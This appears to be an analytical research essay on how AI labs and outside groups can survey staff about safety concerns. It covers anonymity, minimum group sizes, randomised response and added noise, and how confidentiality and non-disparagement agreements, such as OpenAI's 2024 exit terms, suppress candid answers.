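Because the researchers could check the answers, the gap is evidence of misreporting rather than of different people choosing to respond. If the same gap held at a lab where 40% of staff had broken a safety rule, 10% of staff would admit it in a confidential survey and about 30% in an anonymous one. But the percentages come from at most 79 students, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The same students were no more willing to admit to cheating when the researchers described it as common.

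Privacy also made people more truthful in a study described in *Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys* (Diekmann, Höglinger and Jann, 2012), but many still answered falsely. The study compared telephone interviews with online forms on questions about people's academic records. The rate of falsely denying a poor grade average was 83% by telephone and 62% online. For an unsatisfactory grade in a single course, the rates were 33% and 20%. An online form isn't necessarily anonymous, so the comparison mostly shows the effect of not having to tell an interviewer. The false answers given online suggest that people also answer falsely for reasons other than fear of the listener, perhaps including their own embarrassment.

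A trial with American veterans gave a much less tidy result. Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, mailed a questionnaire about trauma, including sexual abuse, to 324 men who had applied for disability benefits for post-traumatic stress disorder. They assigned the men at random to three levels of privacy:

- **Confidential:** an identification number was visible on the questionnaire itself.
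- **Intermediate:** the number was on the return envelope, and the researchers separated the two on opening it.
- **Anonymous:** the envelope had no number, and the men mailed a separate postcard to show that they had replied.

The response rates in the three groups were 56%, 63% and 62%, differences that could be due to chance. Men who had more privacy did not skip fewer sensitive questions. The share who reported sexual abuse was 15% in the confidential group, 33% in the intermediate group and 14% in the anonymous group. If men had stayed silent mainly because they feared being recognized, the anonymous group should have had the highest share.

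Murdoch and colleagues suggest that the three versions of the survey may have attracted different people. In the intermediate group, 65% of respondents had visited a veterans' mental-health service in the past year, compared with 33% in the anonymous group. The researchers knew this because each questionnaire had a code for a few broad facts, such as whether the man was over 50 and whether he had served in the Army. Hundreds of thousands of veterans could share a code, so it didn't identify anyone, but it let the researchers compare those who answered with those who didn't.

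A lab with thousands of employees could use this method to check an anonymous survey for nonresponse bias. It wouldn't work for a team of 12, because a code broad enough to keep people anonymous would contain almost no information about them.

The veterans' trial is weak evidence that privacy does not affect response rates. Murdoch and colleagues designed it to test the effect of paying $20 instead of $10, which raised the response rate from 53% to 68%. With only about 108 men at each level of privacy, they could easily have missed a real ten-point difference. They also compared many outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely, and they had no way to check the men's answers.

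The cheating study is probably a better guide to a safety survey than the study of veterans. A student who admits to cheating has reason to fear punishment from the university, much as an engineer who criticises a launch decision may fear her manager. Veterans had little reason to expect punishment for disclosing abuse they had suffered. The parallel with the engineer is loose, though, because the students were confessing to their own misconduct and she may be describing someone else's.

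Anonymity can make some answers less accurate. The British Psychological Society describes experiments in which Lelkes and colleagues let students eat sweets while they filled in questionnaires, then asked how many they had eaten. Students who answered anonymously were less accurate, whether the researchers promised anonymity before or after the students ate. Plausibly, people take less care when nobody can hold them to an answer, but Lelkes and colleagues were cautious about how far the finding generalises.

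That would be a real drawback for questions about AI capabilities, where METR already complains that staff put too little effort into their answers. A lab might do better to ask about fear of retaliation anonymously and to collect productivity estimates separately, from named staff who are willing to explain their reasoning. The employer could still pressure those staff to change their estimates.

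### A survey in which most people named their employer

Some evidence suggests that people in the AI industry will at least partly identify themselves in surveys. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of AI professionals conducted between November 2023 and March 2024 through groups such as Women in Machine Learning and Black in AI. Of the 796 people who completed the survey, only 39 (about 5%) withheld their employer's name, and 67 said they worked at Google DeepMind. The researchers conclude that respondents generally trusted the survey's anonymity.

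The survey asked some uncomfortable questions, including whether people could report misconduct without fear of retaliation. That question drew relatively many unfavourable answers, so at least some people were willing to name their employer and criticise it on the same form.

But the 5% figure probably understates how many people were wary. It leaves out anyone who saw the survey but didn't start it, and the several hundred who started but didn't finish. Abdulsalam and colleagues also don't make clear whether the 39 include everyone who skipped the question, and 98 people didn't say where their employer was located. More than half of the respondents worked or studied in academia, where 3.6% withheld their employer, compared with 6.5% in industry.

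The questions in this survey were mostly about inclusion, belonging, pay and well-being, and people's willingness to answer varied with the subject. Only 18 people declined to give their age, while 110 declined to give their sexual orientation. An employee might say in a survey that Google DeepMind pays her too little but refuse to say that a safety test was a formality, particularly if only a few people had seen the test.

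Naming a large employer also reveals much less than naming a small team. A respondent who writes "Google" is one of very many people, although anyone with the raw data could quickly narrow them down using the form's other questions, on role, seniority, age, gender, ethnicity and disability. Some people at small companies wrote "startup" instead of the company's name. Abdulsalam and colleagues thought employees like these needed further reassurance that their employer wouldn't see the data, and members of a nine-person safety team have the same reason to want it.

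## Minimum group sizes and deliberately added noise

Survey organisers usually protect small teams by withholding results for any group with fewer respondents than a set minimum, called the aggregation threshold. They can also add random noise to people's answers, so that nobody can be sure what any one respondent really answered. Both methods work well in a company of thousands but are much harder to apply to a safety team of nine.

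### A minimum of ten

For years the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's personnel agency, ran the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey. *How the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey (FEVS) Stays Confidential* (2019), a National Institutes of Health leaflet for its own staff, depicted the results as coming back in units of ten people. OPM's director, Kupor (2026), has since announced in *Annual Employee Survey Administration Requirements* that each agency must now run its own survey.

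OPM's *Employee Survey Playbook* (2026) still sets the minimum group size at ten respondents. It tells agencies to suppress results for smaller groups, and to set a higher threshold where a combination of demographic details could identify someone in a larger group. One of the ten questions that OPM requires, whether employees can disclose a suspected violation of a law or rule without fear of reprisal, would suit an AI lab well.

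England's National Health Service (NHS) uses the same number for its annual staff survey. According to *Guidance for Contractors 2026* (NHS Staff Survey Coordination Centre, 2026), the survey leaves out small groups because readers might identify individuals and because results from so few people are unreliable.

Some organisers set stricter minimums. After OPM cancelled the 2025 federal survey, the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service ran a replacement, which it describes in *Answering your questions about our new Public Service Viewpoint Survey*. The Partnership does not share results for demographic groups of fewer than 30 respondents.

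These thresholds apply to the number of respondents rather than the size of the team. A team of 12 meets a threshold of ten only if at least 83% of its members answer. At the 31% response rate that Anthropic got from the people it messaged directly in 2025, a team would need 33 members to meet it. The nine-person societal impacts team would have fallen short even if everyone had answered.

A threshold doesn't solve the problem of unanimous answers either, since ten people who all agree still meet it.

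NHS contractors must remove names, contact details and ID numbers from comments before passing them to an employer, and may split comments by site or department only where a group has at least nine comments. They must also ensure that nobody can trace a comment to a group of fewer than ten staff by comparing several reports. This last duty is sensible but hard to carry out, because the content of a comment can identify its author.

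A minimum group size only restricts what appears in reports. US agencies must still send the Office of Personnel Management a file with one row per respondent, including a code for the person's work unit.

### How subtraction reveals a hidden team

Suppose 40 people at a lab rate how safe they feel raising concerns, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average is 3.6. The lab also publishes an average of 3.8 for the 32 who don't work on safety. It suppresses the result for the safety team, because only eight people on it responded. Anyone can recover the missing average in three steps:

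total for everyone = 40 × 3.6 = 144

total for the 32 = 32 × 3.8 = 121.6

average for the safety team = (144 − 121.6) / 8 = 2.8

Rounding would not hide that the safety team's average is lower. If the lab rounded both averages to one decimal place, the safety team's true average could be anywhere from 2.35 to 3.25, and even 3.25 is well below the average for everyone else.

More of these sums become possible when an organiser divides up the same answers in more ways. According to the NHS Staff Survey Coordination Centre's *Technical Guide to the 2025 Staff Survey Data* (2025), users of the national dashboards can break results down by 20 characteristics, including age, religion and length of service, and can combine two at a time. Most of the resulting groups are large because the survey has hundreds of thousands of respondents, but many would be small at a lab with only a few hundred.

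The usual remedy is to suppress a second group as well. Say the 32 people are 20 in infrastructure and 12 in product:

| Group | Respondents | Average | One group suppressed | Two groups suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 20 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Product | 12 | 3.6 | 3.6 | hidden |
| Safety | 8 | 2.8 | hidden | hidden |
| Everyone | 40 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

With two results missing, a reader can work out only that the 20 hidden people average (144 − 78) / 20 = 3.3, and 20 is above the threshold. But the remedy fails if the head of product sees the product team's result privately, because she can then subtract it to work out the other missing result. This is quite likely, because managers normally see their own units' results, and OPM recommends this for managers at every level wherever the unit meets the threshold.

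Suppression also removes a lot of useful information. The product team loses a result that it had enough respondents to receive, and the safety team doesn't appear in the report at all. The safety team's members know most directly whether the lab's safety work is sound, and in this example they are by far the least comfortable speaking up. Their answers barely affect the company-wide average. When Anthropic had more than 2,000 staff, a company-wide percentage would have moved by less than half a point if all nine members of the societal impacts team had changed their minds.

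### Pooling teams and pooling years

An organiser could instead pool responses from safety teams at several labs. If four labs' safety teams each have eight respondents, the pooled group has 32, which passes even the stricter threshold of 30.

Readers then can't tell the labs apart. Suppose two people on each of three teams are afraid to raise a concern, along with all eight people on the fourth. The published figure is 14 out of 32, or 44%, which could also mean that three or four people are afraid on every team. A regulator would learn that the industry has a problem but not where to look, and the worst lab would have little reason to change.

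If only two labs pool their results and one knows how its own team answered, it can subtract those answers to work out the other team's result. A pool therefore needs several labs, and none should see its own figures. Finding enough comparable teams may be difficult, because Anthropic's societal impacts team had no direct counterpart at the company's big competitors.

Cryptography can prevent any one organisation from seeing individual answers. Feigenbaum, Pinkas and colleagues, in *Secure computation of surveys*, designed such a system around a survey of salaries in university computer science departments, with a small number of parties doing the main calculation. In a simple version of this idea, a respondent who answers yes, which counts as 1, picks a random number, such as 738, and sends it to one organisation and −737 to another. Each organisation adds up the numbers it receives, and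 they can find out how many people said yes only by combining the two totals. This works as long as they don't share the individual numbers. The method protects answers while they are being added up, but it doesn't limit what the total reveals.

Pooling over time seems easier because a lab can do it alone, but the threshold of ten applies to people, not forms. Four quarterly surveys of a nine-person team produce up to 36 forms, all from the same nine people, most of whom probably give similar answers each time. If three members leave and three join during the year, the pool contains 12 people and meets the threshold.

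By then a lab may have released several models since the first of those surveys, and a warning about rushed testing is much less useful a year later. Pooling across labs seems better for tracking the industry as a whole, but neither kind of pooling can show that one lab's safety team has lost confidence in its employer this month.

### Randomised response

Randomised response adds chance to each answer, so that no single answer reveals the truth but an organiser can still estimate what share of the group a statement applies to. In the version that the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, each respondent privately uses a device such as a spinner to pick one of two opposite statements, for example "I have seen a safety test cut short" and "I have not seen a safety test cut short". She then says whether the statement is true of her, without revealing which one she got.

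The forced-answer version is easier to explain. Each respondent rolls a die where nobody else can see it:

- On a 1, she answers yes, whatever the truth.
- On a 6, she answers no, whatever the truth.
- On a 2, 3, 4 or 5, she answers truthfully.

She therefore has a 2/3 chance of being asked for the truth and a 1/6 chance of each forced answer. If everyone follows the instructions, the share of people who say yes is

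observed rate = 1/6 + (2/3) × true rate

and the organiser can rearrange this to get

true rate = (observed rate − 1/6) / (2/3)

If 70 of 200 employees say yes, the observed rate is 35% and the estimated true rate is 27.5%. Warner's version gives the same formula if the spinner lands on the first statement five times out of six.

An employee who answers yes can say that the answer was forced, but her yes is still evidence about her. In this example, a manager who sees it should raise his estimate of the chance that she has seen a test cut short from 27.5% to about 65%. More forced answers would protect her better but make the survey's estimate less precise.

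Precision is already a serious problem for small teams. If everybody answers truthfully when asked directly, the result for a team has no random error at all. The die adds some. Whatever someone's true answer is, she has a 5/6 chance of giving it and a 1/6 chance of giving the opposite one, so the variance of each recorded answer is 5/6 × 1/6 = 5/36. The standard error of the estimated rate for n people is then

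√(5/36) / (2/3) / √n ≈ 0.56 / √n

| People answering | Added standard error | Approximate 95% range if the true rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16 points | 18% to 82% |
| 200 | 4 points | 42% to 58% |

For a group of 12, the estimate can even be impossible. If only one person says yes, the formula gives a true rate of −12.5%. The method would be useful for a whole research division, but on a safety team the noise that protects individuals would also hide nearly all information about the team as a whole.

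The noise makes subtraction much less of a threat. If the 40 people in the earlier example had answered a yes-or-no question this way, subtraction would give a figure for the eight-person safety team with a standard error of about 20 percentage points.

### When people ignore the die

The formula assumes that people say yes when the die requires it. Someone with no complaint may say no anyway because she would hate to tell her employer that she has one, and nobody can check what she rolled.

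Suppose that 20% of staff have a real complaint, and that everyone without one refuses to give a forced yes. Only people with complaints who rolled anything but a 6 would then say yes, which is 5/6 of 20%, or 16.7% of all staff. From that figure, the formula gives an estimated complaint rate of zero. The lab would announce that nobody has a complaint, and every employee who said yes would be identifiable as having one, because nobody else gave that answer.

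Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, argue that randomised response is in theory no improvement on a direct question wherever people fear retaliation. A respondent sees the die before she chooses what to say, so if a yes is dangerous, she avoids it just as she would if asked directly.

In laboratory experiments reported in an earlier version of the paper, Chassang and Zehnder (2019) found that players departed from the theoretical prediction at first, but converged on it once they could learn from data on how other people had behaved. The method might therefore work the first time a lab uses it and fail later, after staff have discussed it with each other. Chassang and Zehnder conclude that organisations can't rely on it systematically.

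Ordinary surveys provide similar evidence. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, cite tests by Chuang and colleagues in which many respondents disobeyed the instructions and gave the least sensitive answer. They also acknowledge that randomised response has outperformed direct questions in large one-time surveys.

### Noise on one side

Chassang and Zehnder prefer a method called hard garbling, in which the survey software adds the noise. It records every yes as a yes, but changes a fixed share of the no answers to yes. If that share is 20%, the estimate becomes

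true rate = (recorded rate − 0.2) / 0.8

If the software records a yes for 52 of 200 employees, or 26%, the estimated rate of real complaints is 7.5%. Any employee with a recorded yes can plausibly claim that the software put it there, even if her colleagues are too frightened to complain, because the software changes some of their answers to yes. In Chassang and Zehnder's laboratory experiments, this method produced better information than direct questions.

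The added noise protects respondents less when complaints are common. If 7.5% of respondents have a complaint, about 29% of recorded yes answers come from people who have one, but if 50% do, the share rises to 83%. The method therefore suits rare and serious events better than opinions that half a safety team might share.

The organiser must also know in advance which answer is dangerous to give. This is clear when the question is whether a manager has ever pressed someone to soften a test result, but not when it is whether a model could replace a junior researcher, since either answer can suit a lab.

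Boudreau and colleagues reduce the random error by fixing the number of changed answers beforehand. In a group of ten where two people have a real complaint, the standard error is 14 percentage points if the software decides separately for each person whether to change a no to a yes. It falls to about 7 if the organiser instead chooses exactly two of the ten in advance to be recorded as yes, because the only uncertainty left is whether those two would have said yes anyway. Fixing the number gives people less protection if the records leak. A manager who knows the rule and sees five recorded yes answers knows that at least three are real.

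### The garment-factory experiment

Boudreau and colleagues tested this method at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers from a university institute telephoned workers outside working hours and asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The sample was 2,245 workers at two plants. Of those selected, 63% took part, and the interviewers couldn't reach most of the rest.

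The researchers randomly varied three features of the survey:

- For some workers, the system changed 20% of no answers to yes, and the interviewer explained this beforehand. The others answered directly.
- Some interviewers spent extra time building rapport by chatting about family and hobbies.
- Some workers were not asked for their production team or their supervisor's name.

One-sided noise had by far the clearest effect:

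| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Increase with one-sided noise |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points |

The estimates in the right-hand column already allow for the answers that the system changed. In relative terms, reports rose by 45%, 290% and 271%. The last two percentages are so large partly because only six or seven of the about 400 workers in the comparison group made those reports, so the increases in percentage points are a better guide.

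Leaving out the team and supervisor questions had weaker effects. It may have increased reports of physical harassment by 2.9 points, though that could be chance (p = 0.108), and it made no difference to the other two. This is a little discouraging for organisers who hope a form with fewer identifying details will be enough. But the interviewers got the workers' phone numbers from the company's personnel department, so workers may have assumed the researchers knew who they were anyway.

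The researchers had no record of what had happened to each worker, so they couldn't check whether the extra reports were true. Their model assumes that only workers who have been harassed say yes. If some workers misunderstood the explanation and said yes by mistake, the formula would count them as victims. Reports rose by nearly the same amount on all three questions, which would also happen if about one worker in 20 had been confused. This doesn't prove that workers were confused, but the results can't rule it out.

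Another possible explanation is that the interviewers reassured workers. When they explained the noise, they said that the system made it safe to report an issue, and workers may have trusted that statement without understanding how the system worked.

In *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2025) report that they replicated the main result in a community survey and a pilot, and describe plans for a larger trial. They planned to interview 5,377 workers at three to five factories and compare a system that changes 20% of answers with one that changes only 1%, keeping security assurances as similar as possible in every group. If workers respond to the amount of protection, the 20% version should produce more reports. To look for false yes answers, they would also ask whether an accident had killed anyone at the factory and compare the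 replies with newspaper reports.

AI researchers would find the probabilities easier to understand than garment workers might, and a lab could let them inspect the code. They would still have to trust that the lab was running that code. With randomised response, the respondent rolls the die herself, whereas one-sided noise protects her only if the organiser does what it promised. An employee with no complaint might also object to a system that could record one under her name.

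The factory study did get useful information about small teams without singling any of them out. From about seven respondents per team, the researchers estimated that 40% of teams had at least one member who had been sexually harassed, and that only 8% of those teams had two or more. An employer that waited for a second complaint before investigating would therefore miss most cases. A lab with 100 research teams could use the same method to estimate how many contain someone who has seen a test cut short. But the method needs many teams, so a lab with a single safety team can't use it to learn about that team.

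### Repeated surveys

Added noise protects respondents less if an organiser keeps asking the same question. Suppose a lab asks a question every quarter, changes a random 20% of no answers to yes each time, and can link each person's records. Someone with a lasting complaint will have four recorded yes answers after a year. Someone without one has a 0.16% chance of the same record (0.2^4). If 7.5% of staff have complaints, a person with four recorded yes answers is about 98% likely to be one of them. The organiser can avoid this by changing the same people's answers every time or by making the records impossible to link.

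Differential privacy lets organisers track this loss. It guarantees that changing one person's answer can alter the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where the organiser chooses ε in advance. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The forced-answer die meets this standard with a factor of 5, because a person with a complaint is five times as likely to say yes as a person without one (5/6 against 1/6). The factors multiply when the organiser asks again, so four rounds with fresh rolls allow a factor of 5^4 = 625. Since the ε values add when the factors multiply, an organiser can set a total ε for the year and divide it among the reports.

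Organisers can also collect true answers and add noise only to the published totals. This is far more precise for large groups, but somebody must hold the true answers. With ε = 1, a standard method adds noise to the number of yes answers with a standard deviation of about 1.4 people. That is 0.7 percentage points in a group of 200, compared with 4 for the die. In a team of nine, it is about 16 points. If the lab wants four reports a year within the same total ε, the noise in each one quadruples, to nearly 3 points for the group of 200 and 63 points for the team of nine.

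## What confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements do to answers

Minimum group sizes and added noise make it harder to work out who gave an answer, but they don't release anyone from a contract. An employee who has promised not to discuss her employer's business may leave a question blank even if nobody could trace the form to her.

### Four duties and three questions

People use "NDA" loosely for any agreement that restricts what staff may say. These agreements can impose four different duties, and the general release that OpenAI (2024) asked departing employees to sign imposed all four.

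The narrowest duty is to protect trade secrets, such as an unpublished training method. A general NDA covers much more. OpenAI's release counted "policies, operational procedures, staffing, practices" as confidential, and former employees could disclose them only with written consent from the chief operating officer. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even criticism based on public facts. OpenAI's version covered derogatory statements to any third party made in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The last duty is to keep the agreement itself secret. Anyone who signed the release could disclose its terms only to close family, a lawyer, a tax adviser and an accountant.

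Suppose an outside group such as AIWI puts three items to a lab's staff: a statement to rate from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no question and a comment box. On a plain reading of the duties, the risk of a breach depends heavily on the type of item:

| Duty | "I can raise concerns without penalty" | "Was a required test skipped for the last release?" | "Describe the incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect trade secrets | No risk | Little risk | Some risk, if the answer gives technical details |
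| General NDA | Little risk | High risk | High risk |
| Non-disparagement | Some risk, if the score is low | Some risk, if the answer is yes | High risk |
| Hide the agreement | No risk | No risk | Some risk, if the answer mentions the agreement |

A rating discloses an opinion and almost nothing about how the lab works. Answering the other two items means disclosing facts that a general NDA usually covers.

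A general NDA and a non-disparagement clause also affect the results differently. Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 employees know of a skipped test. Under a general NDA, answering "no" discloses something about the lab's practices just as answering "yes" does, so a cautious employee skips the question either way. If half of each group skips it, 15 of the remaining 50 say yes, which is still 30% but from a smaller sample. Under a non-disparagement clause, only "yes" is risky. If half of the 30 skip the question and everyone else answers, 15 of 85 say yes, or 18%. If the 15 who skipped it say "no" instead, the figure is 15%, and there are no blanks to suggest that anyone withheld an answer.

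A lab's survey of its own staff raises fewer contractual problems, because confidentiality and non-disparagement duties mostly concern what people tell outsiders. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, quote one employer's NDA that forbade disclosure to "any person not in the employ of Employer". An NDA worded like that would not have given the 16 people who answered Anthropic's questions about Opus 4.6 a reason for caution, though they had other reasons.

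### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit paperwork banned former employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives. They could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested (already earned) equity, which for many was probably worth millions of dollars.

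In its exit letter, OpenAI told employees with vested units (its form of equity) that they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". In return, they received nothing except the units they already had. The release became void if they didn't sign it within seven days. If OpenAI later established a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal costs.

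Vox also described how OpenAI handled people who hesitated. When one employee asked for an extra week to review the documents, a company representative replied that the release required a signature within seven days. Another employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him papers that threatened to exclude him from future tender offers, in which staff of a private company can occasionally sell their shares, unless he signed. He would have kept his equity but had no obvious way to sell it.

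OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized on 18 May. He said that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Four days later Vox published more documents. According to Business Insider, one showed that Altman had signed incorporation papers in April 2023 for the holding company that manages OpenAI's equity. Vox reported that passages in those papers gave the company almost unlimited power to take equity back. Altman's signature makes the company's claim of an oversight harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that he had read those passages.

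On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. NBC Los Angeles reports that the company also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement terms and to drop them from its standard exit paperwork. It made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticize the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the release covered "a majority" of past employees. *OpenAI Fallout*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that people still under the contract were not allowed to say so, which kept outsiders from counting them.

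The memo, as reported, did not lift the duty of confidentiality. OpenAI's release had stated that the confidentiality agreement each employee signed on joining remained in force. So after the reversal, a former employee could probably say in a survey that she had been afraid to raise concerns, but she still took a risk by saying that the company had skipped a test.

### Anthropic's statement and current terms

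Anthropic's agreements came under scrutiny soon afterwards. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong in 2024 that the company had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, but had included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that this routine use conflicted with Anthropic's mission, that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June, and that anyone who had signed them was free to say so.

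Another user asked whether Anthropic had required some people to keep these agreements secret, and McCandlish replied that the company wasn't claiming otherwise. Neel Nanda, a researcher who left Anthropic in 2022 after six months, confirms in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he signed a concealed non-disparagement clause in exchange for cash, and that Anthropic released him from it when he asked. He had no equity at stake, and says that in hindsight he undervalued his ability to speak freely.

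The non-US employment contracts matter more for surveys than the severance agreements because they applied to current employees. A survey of staff in several countries could have reached some people with a non-disparagement duty and others without one.

Less is public about labs' current terms. The Information reports that OpenAI has removed the exit policy and recently updated its rules for handling whistleblower complaints. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that neither Meta nor Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, replied to its questions about their approach to whistleblowing. A whistleblowing policy describes how a company handles reports made through approved channels, and may not cover whether employees can answer an outsider's questionnaire. A survey organiser would therefore need to see the confidentiality agreement itself or get written permission from the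 lab.

### Whether staff know, and what they fear

A contract can change a survey answer only if employees know roughly what it says, think it covers the survey, and expect trouble if they breach it, and any of these conditions might not hold.

OpenAI's current employees would have struggled to learn about the harshest terms, because the company presented them when people left and barred those who signed from discussing them. The exit agreement would therefore have had little direct effect on a survey of current staff in 2023. People can also forget ordinary NDAs. Sockin and colleagues describe a woman who talked on a podcast about racism at a technology company where she had been an intern, then remembered her NDA and asked the host to take the episode down. If she had been answering a survey, she would have given a candid answer that she would not have given the next day. A reminder about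 confidentiality at the top of a form could therefore reduce candour without changing anyone's obligations.

Employees who know the terms can read them very differently. In the LessWrong discussion of *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, one former employee recalls assuming that OpenAI could not possibly mean to sue people for saying something true and reasonable. Another noticed, after OpenAI released him from the non-disparagement clause, that he still had a duty not to reveal that the clause had existed. He didn't mention his release until HR gave him permission, though he suspected that he might be unusually cautious.

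His caution was at least based on a written term. Two anecdotes can't establish how often people stay silent about things their contracts allow them to say, but they show that a survey organiser can't infer what respondents feel free to say just by reading the contract.

Enforcement has been rare where we can observe it. OpenAI says it never took back anyone's vested equity, but Meta enforced an arbitration clause that barred a former policy director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her book about the company. Transformer reports that she was still avoiding the subject on stage late in 2025. Survey organisers also have some reason to worry, since an AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's founder declined to name the company.

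Even a small chance of enforcement can deter an employee from answering. Suppose she has $2 million in vested equity and thinks there is a 0.5% chance of losing it if she answers a question. Her expected loss is $10,000, and she gains almost nothing personally from answering. Bullock and Arnold (2025) similarly argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the threat of a lawsuit can deter people even if the company would lose. They add that OpenAI's promise not to enforce its terms left other labs free to propose similar ones.

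If the survey is truly anonymous, an employee should think the risk of being penalized for breaching her agreement is close to zero, since nobody could show that she had. But only employees who trust the anonymity will believe this, and some people will keep a promise even when they can't be caught breaking it.

### What happened when states narrowed NDAs

Sockin and colleagues provide the best evidence that these agreements change what people report. They studied reviews on Glassdoor, a website where workers anonymously rate their employers from one to five stars, before and after three US states stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. California's law took effect in January 2019, New Jersey's in March 2019 and Illinois's in January 2020. California's law was the broadest. It covered all unlawful acts in the workplace, named non-disparagement agreements and applied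 to contracts already signed.

A simple comparison of ratings before and after the laws would be misleading, because the same states passed other workplace laws at around the same time. The researchers therefore used the fact that NDAs are more common in some industries than in others. In a separate survey of 33,000 workers, coverage ranged from 41% in construction to 70% in professional, scientific and technical services. The analysis had two steps:

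1. Within each state that changed its law, measure how much more ratings fell in industries with many NDAs than in industries with few.
2. Subtract the same difference in states that didn't change their laws.

The first step removes changes that affected every industry in a state equally, and the second removes national trends within an industry. The resulting estimate was −0.270 stars for a move from no NDA coverage to complete coverage. The researchers multiplied this by the average coverage of about 60% to get the effect in a typical industry, 0.16 stars, which is about 5% of the average rating. They scaled most of their other results in the same way:

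| Outcome | Average in the sample | Estimated change in a typical industry |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 3.48 stars | −0.16 stars |
| Reviews giving one star | 14.3% | +2.3 points |
| Reviews giving five stars | 32.3% | −4.7 points |
| Reviews mentioning harassment or bullying | 1.9% | +0.4 points |
| Job title hidden in reviews of one to three stars | 16.0% | −3.6 points |

The section of the review on an employer's disadvantages also grew longer, while the section on its advantages didn't. The paper reports an 8% increase, but that figure seems to apply to an industry with complete NDA coverage. Scaled like the other results, it would be about 5%.

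The version published in the journal *PNAS* in 2026 has similar numbers. According to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), ratings fell by about 6%, with the drop concentrated among firms whose ratings were already low, and mentions of harassment rose by 24%.

Ratings also fell for matters that have little to do with unlawful conduct, such as career opportunities. This is some evidence that the agreements had also deterred criticism the laws did not protect, such as complaints about slow promotion. But a reviewer who finally feels able to report harassment may also rate her employer lower on everything else, which would produce the same pattern.

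Reviewers' willingness to identify themselves is especially relevant to staff surveys. After the laws changed, people who gave low ratings became about 23% less likely to hide their job titles, and the drop was larger among reviews that mentioned harassment. Before the laws, then, some critics had apparently been protecting themselves by withholding details instead of staying silent. However, Glassdoor changed its form in December 2018, just before California's law took effect, in a way that made hidden job titles rarer everywhere. The shifts were similar in industries with many and few NDAs, which makes it less likely that the new form explains the result.

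If critics at a lab hide their details in the same way, results for individual teams will look too favourable. If 8 members of a 20-person team are critical and half of them leave the team question blank, the team appears to have 4 critics among 16 respondents, or 25% instead of 40%, even though every answer was honest.

The size of these effects is uncertain. No industry in the data had NDA coverage below 41%, so the 0.16-star figure depends on assuming the linear trend continues down to zero coverage. The widest observed gap in coverage, between construction and professional services, corresponds to only about 0.08 stars. The study also relies on laws in only three states. When the researchers assigned the three laws to randomly chosen states 500 times, 5% of the simulations produced an estimate more negative than the real one. New Jersey's law, the narrowest, had no statistically significant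 effect by itself.

The laws also protected workers from retaliation, so some people may have spoken up because they felt safer in their jobs rather than because their contracts had changed. Comparing industries rules out this explanation only if the protection had the same effect in all of them.

An early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that safety and other working conditions improved after states limited NDAs. If so, ratings fell because greater candour outweighed real improvements, not because workplaces got worse. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) finds that after states weakened NDAs, news articles about the affected companies became more numerous and more negative, particularly on legal issues and social responsibility.

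None of these studies measures answers to a confidential questionnaire at an AI lab. Employers can read Glassdoor reviews, so the agreements might have less effect on answers to a survey that publishes only totals. But lab employees may have far more money at stake than the average reviewer, which would make them more cautious.

### Looking for the effect in a survey

To check whether NDAs are suppressing answers, an analyst could start by comparing how often staff skip factual questions about the lab's practices and rating scales about their own experience. If NDAs are the problem, staff should skip the factual questions much more often. The form needs a separate "don't know" option, because most employees won't know whether the lab skipped a test. A factual question of similar difficulty about something the lab has already published would also help. Someone who skips only the question about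 unpublished practices is probably worried about confidentiality, since a person who found the form tedious would skip both.

Some respondents normally skip sensitive questions. In a university workplace survey, *A PERMA-nent solution to understanding psychological wellbeing?*, 10.1% of respondents preferred not to say whether they suspected they had a psychological health problem. The paper cites earlier research with rates between 0.87% and 8.15% for subjects such as income and sexual activity. A 10% skip rate on a question about safety tests would therefore be weak evidence that contracts were deterring answers. The evidence would be stronger if only 1% skipped the question about published material.

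A low skip rate wouldn't prove that people felt free to answer, because an analyst can't tell a false "no" to the question about a skipped test from an honest one. If the survey asks people why they skipped a question, an employee who must keep her agreement secret can't tick "I have signed something that prevents me from answering". She could tick a vaguer option, such as "I prefer not to answer", but the analyst would learn less from it.

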